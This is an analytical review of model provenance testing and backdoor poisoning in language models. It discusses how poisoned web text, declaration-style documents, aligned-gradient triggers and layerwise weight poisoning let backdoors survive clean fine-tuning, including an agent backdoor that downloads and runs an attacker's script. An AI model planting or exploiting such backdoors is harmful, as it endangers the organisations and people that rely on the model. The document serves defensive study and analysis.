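Open weights make part of the problem far easier. For comparison, Ogawa and colleagues linked the models whose weights were closest, which recovered every link in every tree but not which model in each linked pair was derived from the other. An earlier method, MoTHer, also infers this direction, using the shape of the weight distribution.

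### Nemotron and Qwen

Researchers can check derivation tests on real products by using NVIDIA's Nemotron models, because NVIDIA documents where their weights came from. Some descend from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama, and some from models that NVIDIA trained itself. A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its origin; AceReason-Nemotron-7B, for instance, is a fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model, which is itself a fine-tuned Qwen.

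*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ancestry was still detectable. Cisco and a company called VAIL ran the study, each testing its own technology. For this study, Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit took fingerprints from the models' weights, and VAIL took them from the models' behaviour on fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in each company's catalogue (15 of Cisco's 184 and 100 of VAIL's 1,159) and counted how many were Qwen models.

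| Documented source of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the order that the documents predict, and randomly reshuffling the models among the groups almost never produced an ordering this clear. This is convincing evidence about the groups but much weaker evidence about any one model. On Cisco's measure, a Nemotron model built on Qwen had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest, compared with nearly two expected by chance. Other Nemotron models built on Qwen were probably among the rest, but they did not count as Qwen. Individual shares ranged from 7% to 33% in both the Qwen group and the NVIDIA group, so nobody could have sorted those models by this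 number alone.

The methods give different results for the models that NVIDIA trained itself. These models' behaviour resembles Qwen's more than chance would predict, but their weights do not. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the similar behaviour. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but cannot rule out that the results differ because of differences between the catalogues or the fingerprints. They also say that the ancestry labels come from the documents, and that similarity alone would not prove descent.

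Cisco's tool can also compare two models directly, which is closer to what the hospital needs. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), it was right on 107 of 111 test pairs (96.4%). Cisco built and ran that test itself.

### Unlisted parents and missing teachers

These methods all compare the suspect model with models the tester already has in mind. Cisco's first public database held fingerprints for roughly 150 base models. If the vendor started from a private model, or one too obscure to be listed, the hospital might find no match and wrongly conclude that the vendor had told the truth.

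Weight tests would also miss a teacher model used for distillation, such as GPT-4o for the Emory model. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher. Shang and colleagues tried to detect stolen image classifiers that had been distilled into smaller networks to hide their origin. They detected 76% of these copies when the student reached 65% accuracy and 36% when it reached 49%. The paper calls the first result almost perfect, which is an overstatement because the test missed about a quarter of the copies. Even the best of these students was a poor copy, since the original classifier was 90% accurate.

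Identifying the teacher of a distilled model is becoming a separate research area. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detecting distillation by examining a single model as "quite difficult", but identifies the teacher almost perfectly when an earlier version of the student is available for comparison. A weight test might identify that earlier version by showing that the vendor started from Gemma. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only text from the student and the candidate teachers, but someone still has to choose the candidates.

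Even a certain match reveals nothing about the ancestor's training data, which, as with Llama 3, the developer may never have released.

### When an ancestor turns out to be faulty

Knowing a model's lineage becomes far more useful once someone finds a fault in a source model. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular one, the hospital's engineers would need to know which of its dozens of models, from different suppliers, to examine first. With the test of Nikolić and colleagues, they could collect the answers of the faulty model and the controls once and reuse them for every suspect. In the experiments, choosing more informative prompts cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500 with no loss of accuracy. At the reported recall, the search would still miss one or two of every ten descendants, so the engineers should use the weights wherever they can get them.

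It also matters which model is the parent, because a fault in a parent's weights can pass to its derivatives but not the other way. If the backdoor first appeared in a fine-tuned model, the base model and its other derivatives did not inherit it, but a test that shows only that the models are related would put them all under suspicion. Ogawa and colleagues give two further reasons to identify the parent: jailbreak prompts optimised on a source model work better on its derivatives than prompts optimised on unrelated models, and at least one backdoor detector performs worse without the base model's weights.

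If the researchers have also published the trigger, the hospital can try it on each descendant to find out whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning.

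## Poisoned web text that survives clean post-training

A backdoor planted in web text has to survive the developer's post-training before it can reach the hospital. Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test this from the start of pretraining, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that included 0.1% poison, turned them into chatbots using clean data, and found that three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attacker may not need to control a fixed percentage of the data. In their tests, 250 planted documents were enough to make every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish in response to the trigger, even though the largest had trained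 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. But Souly and colleagues measured this backdoor straight after pretraining and left open whether it would survive realistic post-training. They tried to remove a different backdoor, which switched the model's answers from English to German. Clean fine-tuning designed to counter that behaviour reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia-6.9B. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the tested behaviours as low-stakes.

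Only the jailbreak attack failed to persist in the 2024 experiments. Its trigger was supposed to make the chatbot answer harmful requests, but it did not measurably raise the rate of harmful answers. However, answers to triggered prompts often degenerated into nonsense, so some of the backdoor remained.

### An agent trained on poisoned pages

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could give a model a more dangerous behaviour that would survive longer post-training. They built agents, models whose outputs a program carries out as actions, in this case terminal commands. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, and so could use the backdoor for purposes they had not planned when they planted it.

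The team used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). They trained each model from random weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. That is roughly half a million documents, judging by the counts the paper gives for smaller doses.

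Post-training then used only clean data. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples of terminal commands, general conversation and safe answers, then preference training for safety, and finally reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check. The simulated attacker knew nothing about these stages, not even the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's. Hu and colleagues trained each of the main poisoned models three times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

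If the hospital downloaded a base model (one that has only been pretrained) and trained it into an assistant on its own clean records, the hospital would be in the same position as the developer in this experiment.

### Demonstrating a behaviour and stating a rule

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a maintenance note, that presents the connection between trigger and command as established fact, without a conversation for the model to imitate.

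Declarations were far more effective than demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues had used, even though demonstrations look more like the situation in which the backdoor is meant to work. Hu and colleagues counted a test as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 sampled answers. By this measure, after all the post-training, declarations gave the 4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 92.7% with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. Demonstrations gave 3.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

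According to the paper, demonstrations teach a pattern of response that clean conversations can overwrite, whereas declarations teach false knowledge that the model can apply in any format. Clean training in how to use a terminal does not correct that knowledge. This explanation fits earlier work in which fine-tuning on documents that merely stated a fact changed how a model acted, but it remains a hypothesis. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may account for part of the gap.

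Other evidence suggests that prose is not always more durable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. Some looked like chat transcripts, some had question-and-answer labels, and some had no labels at all. After clean fine-tuning of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the unlabelled text had no remaining effect, while the two labelled formats still shifted the model's preference by two to three percentage points. (The unlabelled passages were still questions followed by answers, so they were not quite declarations in Hu and colleagues' sense.)

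### Rare and ordinary triggers

A rare trigger is a fixed sequence of characters that almost never occurs in normal text. The attacker must put it somewhere the agent will find it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The ordinary trigger in this study was any file path that included the name of a particular company. Such paths are common on that company's own computers, so an employee's request can set off the backdoor without any further action by the attacker. The trigger worked equally well with paths that did not appear in the poisoned text, so the models had learned the general pattern.

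An ordinary trigger for the hospital might be the name of its patient-records system. Unlike the one-in-ten-million trigger assumed earlier, this name could appear in nearly every task the hospital gives an agent. The hospital might discover the backdoor in its own testing if it tested with real file paths. Testers elsewhere, including the source model's developer, might never encounter it.

The ordinary trigger was much more effective than the rare one, but the two were also tested on different tasks. In the rare-trigger tests, the user asked for something unrelated to downloading, such as a check on recently changed files, and the trigger appeared in a pasted message or log. The experimenters had removed any request to download or install software from these tests. In the ordinary-trigger tests, the user asked the agent to set up software, and at least one request explicitly called for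 a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request, which probably made the backdoor easier to set off.

### From base model to agent

The table gives the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model poisoned with declarations. "Any of 32" is the paper's main measure, and "single sample" is the share of all sampled answers that contained the command.

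| After this stage | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single sample | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning can bring out a backdoor by teaching the model to answer requests with commands. Before fine-tuning, a base model only continues text and has not learned the chat template, so it rarely produces a usable command of any kind and scores about zero on ordinary terminal tasks. After fine-tuning, the association it learned in pretraining affects which command it produces, even if none of the clean examples contains the malicious command.

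The backdoor was sometimes detectable in the base model. With the ordinary trigger, the three base models behind the 30.2% average ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, although they differed only in their random seeds. All three were above 80% after fine-tuning. So even if the hospital knew the trigger and tried it on a base model, a negative result would not show that the model was safe to build on.

Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed little. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much more active in other circumstances. On test inputs that resembled the training tasks, the backdoor appeared in at most 0.2% of tests after supervised fine-tuning and in 40 to 98% after clean reinforcement learning. On other inputs, it appeared in 13 to 30% of tests after reinforcement learning. But the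 poison was in the fine-tuning data and taught the agent to consult an outside service controlled by the attacker. The service could return correct answers, so the agent earned more reward by using it. The malicious command in Hu and colleagues' experiment had no such advantage.

The poisoned agents almost never produced the malicious command without a trigger. They never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal requests, after any stage of post-training. On the tests built for the rare trigger, but with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained without poison never produced it. The experimenters did not test the poisoned agents on the software-setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is uncertain how specific the ordinary trigger is.

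Capability tests did not reveal the poison either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After full post-training, the models poisoned with declarations began with the right command on 67.2% of the terminal requests and the clean model on 64.6%. That difference is within the sampling error, which is nearly three percentage points for 300 requests. The poisoned models matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time and the clean model 11.9%.

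### What 32 tries do to a percentage

As in the earlier example with ten answers per test, repeated tries can make a rare behaviour look common. If an agent has an 8% chance of producing the malicious command each time it answers a prompt, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 answers is 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. A headline rate of 93% could therefore describe an agent with only an 8% chance per answer.

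The actual single-sample rate for the ordinary trigger was much higher, at 50.9%. If every prompt had had that same chance of producing the command, the success rate over 32 tries would have been almost 100%. It was 92.7% because the prompts differed, and about 7% of them never produced the command in any of the 32 answers. For a given average, such differences can only lower the success rate over repeated tries, so a score of 92.7% implies a single-sample average of at least about 8%.

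With the rare trigger, the command appeared in 1.8% of single samples. If every prompt had the same chance of producing it, 44% of prompts would have done so at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The successes were concentrated on a few prompts, where roughly one answer in six contained the command.

Hu and colleagues justify their measure on the grounds that an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but an agent that meets the trigger 32 times will usually do so in 32 different tasks rather than repeatedly in the same one. If those tasks resembled the test prompts, the risk from the rare trigger would be closer to 44% than to 10.5%. For someone running the agent once, the relevant figures are 1.8% for the rare trigger and 50.9% for the ordinary one.

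These rates also count only commands produced, since the experimenters searched the agents' answers for the command and did not run it. A separate model judged that 98.5% of sampled commands produced with the ordinary trigger, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one, would have worked as written.

### Model size and the number of documents

The backdoor was more effective in larger models. The next table shows success rates in 32 tries after all post-training, for models poisoned with declarations at the full 0.1% dose. The ranges cover the three training runs at each size.

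| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Range | Rare trigger | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. The trend is convincing for the ordinary trigger, where the worst run at 4 billion parameters scored higher than the best run at either smaller size. The evidence is weaker for the rare trigger because the ranges of results for different model sizes overlap.

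It becomes weaker still in the experiments with less poison. These gave the following success rates for the rare trigger in 32 tries after all post-training. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the larger models trained on more clean text (15, 40 and 100 billion tokens).

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
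| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model had a far higher success rate than the largest. It also did better than all three models of its own size that received the full dose. The paper attributes a smaller irregularity in the 4-billion-parameter results to chance variation between runs, and the same explanation seems likely here. But if chance can produce differences this large, three runs at each size are too few to establish a trend for the rare trigger, so the paper's statement that success rises with size "across all poisoning configurations" is too strong.

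Using 250 documents also failed, with a success rate of zero after post-training in all five runs across both triggers, although that number had been enough for Souly and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that gibberish, the output in their attack, is easier to learn than an exact command containing a particular web address. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter model barely kept the backdoor. It produced the command in 0.07% of single samples with the trigger, and never on the same tasks without it.

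Other studies do not settle how model size affects persistence. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found the opposite trend, with larger models retaining less of it. At a 0.1% dose, the poison shifted base models' preferences by about 20 percentage points at every size tested. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 in one with 1.3 billion. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to an attack that made the chatbot repeat its private instructions, but they saw no clear pattern for the other three attacks. These results may disagree because the hidden behaviours were very different.

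Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, approached scaling from another direction, by measuring how much corrupted data harms a model's predictions of clean text. If ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupt, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ Cεᵃ.

A simple theory predicts an exponent a of 2, because error is at a minimum at the best weights for clean data, and a small shift from a minimum raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. The exponents fitted to the experiments were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The law describes general damage and doesn't measure the strength of a backdoor, which may succeed without causing measurable damage, as Hu and colleagues' benchmark scores show.

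### How far the result extends

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one, but say that confirming this would take far larger training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards. Commercial developers also often add a stage after pretraining focused on high-quality data, and nobody has tested whether this kind of backdoor would survive that stage. The trend could continue as models grow, or heavier post-training could reverse it. The results from small models show that clean post-training does not reliably remove poison.

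Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the poisoned documents and the test prompts, and this could have raised the success rates. The experimenters kept the topics and styles separate, but two sets of text by the same model may still resemble each other more than either resembles real users' requests. The hidden behaviour was also a fixed command, so the study leaves open whether an attacker could plant one that adapts to context, such as a tendency to write subtly insecure code.

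The experimenters could also measure the backdoor at every stage because they had chosen its trigger and command, whereas a hospital with a downloaded model knows neither.

Finally, they added the poison to a dataset that others had already filtered, so the poison itself was never filtered. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in reader comments on web pages would reach the training data. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled carried comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they substituted in a simulation, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these figures gives text aimed at a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. Placing half a million, the approximate number in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, would require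 trying nearly 400 million pages. However, an attacker could also publish whole websites.

### Filtering the data and checking the actions

The obvious defence is to keep poison out of the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text and screen for suspicious documents. They say screening is hard because a filter has to catch nearly all the poison if a small amount is enough, and because a declaration that mentions an ordinary file path looks much like any other technical document. Graf and colleagues suggest more specifically that developers could remove reader comments or filter them separately, treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and compare successive copies of a page to find text that has recently appeared.

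Searching the training data for the malicious text may not reveal poisoning. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to give a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. The method was meant to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker might use a similar one.

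Checking one dataset at a time can also be misleading. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned small models on examples of cheating at programming tasks that all carried the same distinctive instruction. On its own this data had little effect, and about 7% of the model's answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, much as before training. When they mixed in clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present. Their explanation is that the clean examples separate the instruction from the task, so the model comes to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction alone. An auditor who trained a test model on each dataset separately could therefore approve both. These experiments concerned fine-tuning, and the effect may not occur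 in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put a few harmless backdoors into their own large pretraining runs and check which ones survive. This would provide evidence about frontier models that outside researchers cannot afford to gather, though it would not remove any real poison.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command before it can do harm. The organisation running the agent can confine it to an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, restrict it to approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. A separate classifier can screen each command before it runs.

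These precautions would protect a hospital that used an agent to manage its files. They would do little for the model that reads radiology reports, because it runs no commands. If a backdoor made that model overlook a bleed, its output would be a wrong but permitted label, so permission checks would not stop it. The hospital would have to find the backdoor with scanning software or remove it by further training. Filtering the pretraining data would not help if the attacker had tampered with the finished weights.

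## Poisoned weights and what later fine-tuning removes

An attacker who tampers with a finished model can fine-tune a copy on the kind of data a victim is likely to use, check whether the backdoor still works, and keep adjusting the model before uploading it. The hospital's engineers then fine-tune the downloaded model on a few thousand clean reports. This sometimes removes the backdoor, but in published experiments the backdoor still worked afterwards on anywhere from 0% to 100% of test inputs containing the trigger.

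### From image classifiers to BERT

Full fine-tuning worked against early, simple backdoors in image classifiers, but the backdoors survived if a user retrained only the last layer. When Goldblum and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020, even attacks designed for transfer learning failed against full fine-tuning, and they listed building a backdoor that could survive it as an open problem.

A solution for language models appeared the same year. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned BERT, a small text model from Google, and then fine-tuned all its weights on clean data. The fine-tuned models classified film reviews as positive or negative, detected toxic posts or filtered spam. The triggers were rare, meaningless letter combinations. On the film reviews, the strongest attack made the model label every triggered negative review as positive,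 while an unpoisoned model made that mistake 4.2% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for the unpoisoned model.

The attacker did not need the victim's data. When the experimenters prepared the poison with a different set of film reviews, a simple attack flipped the classification of only 14.5% of triggered reviews after fine-tuning, but an attack designed to survive fine-tuning flipped 99.8%. Spam filters were harder to attack, and the attacks that left the filter working normally flipped at most about 60% of triggered messages, perhaps because spam contains so many other telltale signs.

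BERT is tiny by current standards, and we can't infer much from either the belief or its refutation about how often a backdoor survives fine-tuning in a modern model. But Kurita and colleagues' explanation of why backdoors survive applies to any network trained by gradient descent.

### What one training step does to a backdoor

Let L_P be the poison's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output, and let L_FT be the loss on the fine-tuning data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights a short way against the gradient of L_FT. This changes the poison's loss by approximately

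−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The approximation leaves out terms proportional to η².

If a model has only two weights and the poison gradient is (1, 0), the backdoor is sensitive at that point only to the first weight. With a step size of 0.1, a fine-tuning gradient of (−0.5, 1) gives an inner product of −0.5 and raises the poison's loss by 0.05. A fine-tuning gradient of (0, 1) gives an inner product of zero and leaves the poison's loss unchanged, because the step moves only the second weight.

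A rise of 0.05 sounds trivial, but such rises accumulate. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the attacker's output, one step multiplies that probability by about 0.95, which turns 99% into 94%. A hundred identical steps would take it below 1%. (In a real model the gradients would change along the way.)

Fine-tuning data that never resembles the trigger tends towards the second case, most clearly when the trigger is a rare word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. If a fragment never occurs in the hospital's reports, the model does not look up its embedding during fine-tuning, so the gradient for those numbers is usually zero. Kurita and colleagues exploited this by giving their trigger words embeddings similar to those of strongly positive words. They expected a common word to make a poor trigger, because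 it would set off the backdoor too often and fine-tuning would overwrite it.

The rest of the network offers no such guarantee. A backdoor that makes the hospital's model miss a bleed has to act through layers that also process ordinary reports, so the two gradients can overlap there. Even when the inner product is zero, the η² terms remain, and they quadruple when the step size doubles. This may be why fine-tuning with larger steps removes more of a backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues raised the step size, the strongest attack's flip rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 65%. They suggested fine-tuning near the largest step size that keeps training stable. In their tests, however, larger steps combined with smaller batches also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two percentage points.

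The inner product can also be positive. A fine-tuning gradient of (0.5, 1) would lower the poison's loss by 0.05, so the user's training would strengthen the backdoor. An attacker can aim for this, or even leave a backdoor unfinished for the user's training to complete.

### Lower layers

Fine-tuning adapts a model's upper layers to the new task more than its lower layers, which process the input first and mostly do general work that many tasks share. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that ordinary poisoning also changed mainly the upper layers, where later training would overwrite it. They therefore trained every layer of BERT to respond to the trigger.

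After fine-tuning with large steps, the backdoor flipped the model's label on 56.5% of triggered film reviews in one test, compared with 12% and 18% for two earlier methods. An unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label 8.9% of the time. But the rate was only 15% when the poison was prepared on one review dataset and the model was fine-tuned on another with longer texts, and the earlier methods did slightly better in one spam test.

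If the hospital freezes the lower layers, as engineers often do to save computing time, the weights in those layers do not change. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, so the backdoor disappears only if the small added matrices happen to counteract it. However, backdoors do not always sit in the lower layers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that traced backdoors to early layers and another that found signs of them concentrated in deeper layers.

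### Four outcomes in modern agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest modern evidence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They ran 115 experiments on agents built from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which used software tools to carry out simulated office, banking and household tasks. In each experiment, they planted a backdoor, fine-tuned the agent again and tested how it responded to the original trigger.

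They could combine any trigger with any harmful action. The triggers included the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The actions included deleting a file, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Before the second fine-tune, these backdoors activated in nearly 100% of tests with the trigger and almost never without it.

Half the examples in the second fine-tune were normal, and the other half installed a second backdoor whose trigger and action the defender had chosen. This is the first stage of defensive poisoning, a defence in which the defender installs a known backdoor and then removes it with further training, hoping to remove the unknown one too. The table shows the results of the first stage alone.

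| Outcome | Effect of the original trigger afterwards | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Original action in 5% of tests or fewer, without rerouting | about 56% |
| Rerouting | Second backdoor's action in more than 15% of tests | 19 runs |
| Persistence | Original action in more than 15% of tests | 15 runs |
| Partial survival | Original action in between 5% and 15% of tests | 10 runs |

The paper gives the combined share of the last three outcomes as about 44%, but 44 of 115 runs is 38%. It also describes the 15 persistent backdoors as fully persistent, but under the definition in its appendix, a backdoor that fell from 100% to 20% would count as persistent.

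Later fine-tuning can reroute a backdoor, so that the same trigger causes a different harmful action. An agent that used to delete a file when it met the attacker's trigger might now transfer money instead. Engineers who checked only for deleted files would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations, the original action never persisted. The original trigger either stopped working or set off the new action instead. The experiment's design may partly explain this. The training examples taught the agents to announce, before acting, that they had recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared the same announcement. Training the second backdoor could therefore change which action followed that announcement. A real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement, so defenders should not count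 on this pattern.

Backdoors were harder to erase when several were planted at once. With two to four in the same model, the second fine-tune erased only 28 of 78 (36%). These results all come from one model and one set of tasks, and they do not show how often the hospital's own clean records would erase a backdoor.

### Training on clean data only

The *MetaBackdoor* experiment comes closer to the hospital's situation. Its backdoor made the model reveal the operator's private instructions when the input exceeded a certain length, with no special wording needed. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor worked every time on inputs a few tokens over that threshold. Clean training on news articles left accuracy normal and weakened the backdoor, but it remained about 40% effective.

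Another of their experiments tested clean data that does contain the trigger. While planting a backdoor that responded to one exact input length, they mixed in normal examples of the same length with correct answers. The backdoor's success rate was 97% with 20 such examples and 78% with 100. This fits the gradient account, since these examples contradict the poison. For a backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length, the success rate fell only from 98% to 95%.

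Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1-8B and tested ways to remove them. As a control, they trained on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, which left the backdoors' success rates essentially unchanged. The hospital's 2,000 reports would contain far fewer tokens. But the clean text came from the same collection as the text used to plant the backdoors, so the model had little new to learn from it. Training on an unfamiliar task might have changed the weights more.

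Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, compared the effect of clean fine-tuning on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews, and the triggers were a single word, a phrase or a whole paragraph. All nine backdoors started with success rates between 88% and 100%. The rates after fine-tuning on clean reviews were:

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
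|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.6% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Phrase | 22.8% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Paragraph | 100.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% |

The same clean fine-tuning nearly erased the single-word backdoor in Mistral but hardly weakened it in Qwen. Within Mistral, the result depended almost entirely on the trigger, so an engineer who had tested only one known backdoor could have concluded that clean fine-tuning always works or that it never does.

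### Repeated fine-tuning

A model in use for several years may go through many rounds of training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether a backdoor could survive two rounds of fine-tuning. The trigger made a model refuse to judge the sentiment of a film review. In the first round, they fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, the same task that the attacker had poisoned. In the second, they trained it on programming and mathematics, mixed with some clean reviews so that it would not forget the earlier task.

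They planted the backdoor in four ways. One used rare words as the trigger, another used a trigger optimised to be easy to implant, and a third edited the weights directly. The fourth, their own method, chose a trigger for which the gradient of the poison's loss pointed in a similar direction to that of the ordinary task's loss. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Type of backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
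|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Easily implanted trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Edited weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The aligned backdoor also kept 99% to 100% of its strength in two Qwen2.5 models. The simpler data-poisoning attacks mostly faded, which explains why some earlier researchers found fine-tuning effective as a defense. The edited-weights backdoor was unreliable from the start but lost almost none of its strength in the larger two models.

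The gradient account can explain the fourth row. If the attacker makes the gradients for the ordinary task and the backdoor point the same way, every step that improves the task also helps the backdoor. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the gradients was 0.60 for the aligned trigger and 0.20 for a rare-word trigger, whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. Since 0.20 is still positive, the rare-word backdoor should have grown slightly stronger on the simple account. This mismatch may not refute the account, because Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text, not its weights, and the gradients would have changed during training.

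Methods meant to stop a model from forgetting its earlier task also preserved the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the clean reviews out of the second round for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the aligned backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. With the reviews included, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy was 88%. Freezing part of the network also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%. If the hospital mixed old training data into each yearly update, it could preserve a backdoor along with the skill it wanted to keep.

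A careful user might have noticed something wrong with that model, because after both rounds it solved only 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. But the gap almost disappeared when the experimenters reversed the order of the rounds, and the other two models showed no such loss. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so the near-perfect persistence may not extend to much larger ones.

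### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known test of whether backdoors persist in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in models, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which developers use to make models safe. According to a summary by Huang and colleagues, some of the hidden behaviours persisted through all three, and adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

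That second result makes sense because adversarial training uses only the inputs that testers can find. If those inputs merely resemble the trigger, training the model to behave well on them teaches it to tell the real trigger from imitations. The backdoor then activates on fewer inputs, which makes it harder to find, but it still activates on the trigger the attacker will use.

Later work supports the general finding but shows that it depends on the model and the training. The phrase trigger in Lin and colleagues' table is a statement of the current year, as in *Sleeper Agents*. After clean fine-tuning, it still worked in every test on Llama-3-8B but in only 23% of tests on Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the safety training from *Sleeper Agents*, so this is not a replication. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, neither preference training nor reinforcement learning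 did much to remove the backdoor.

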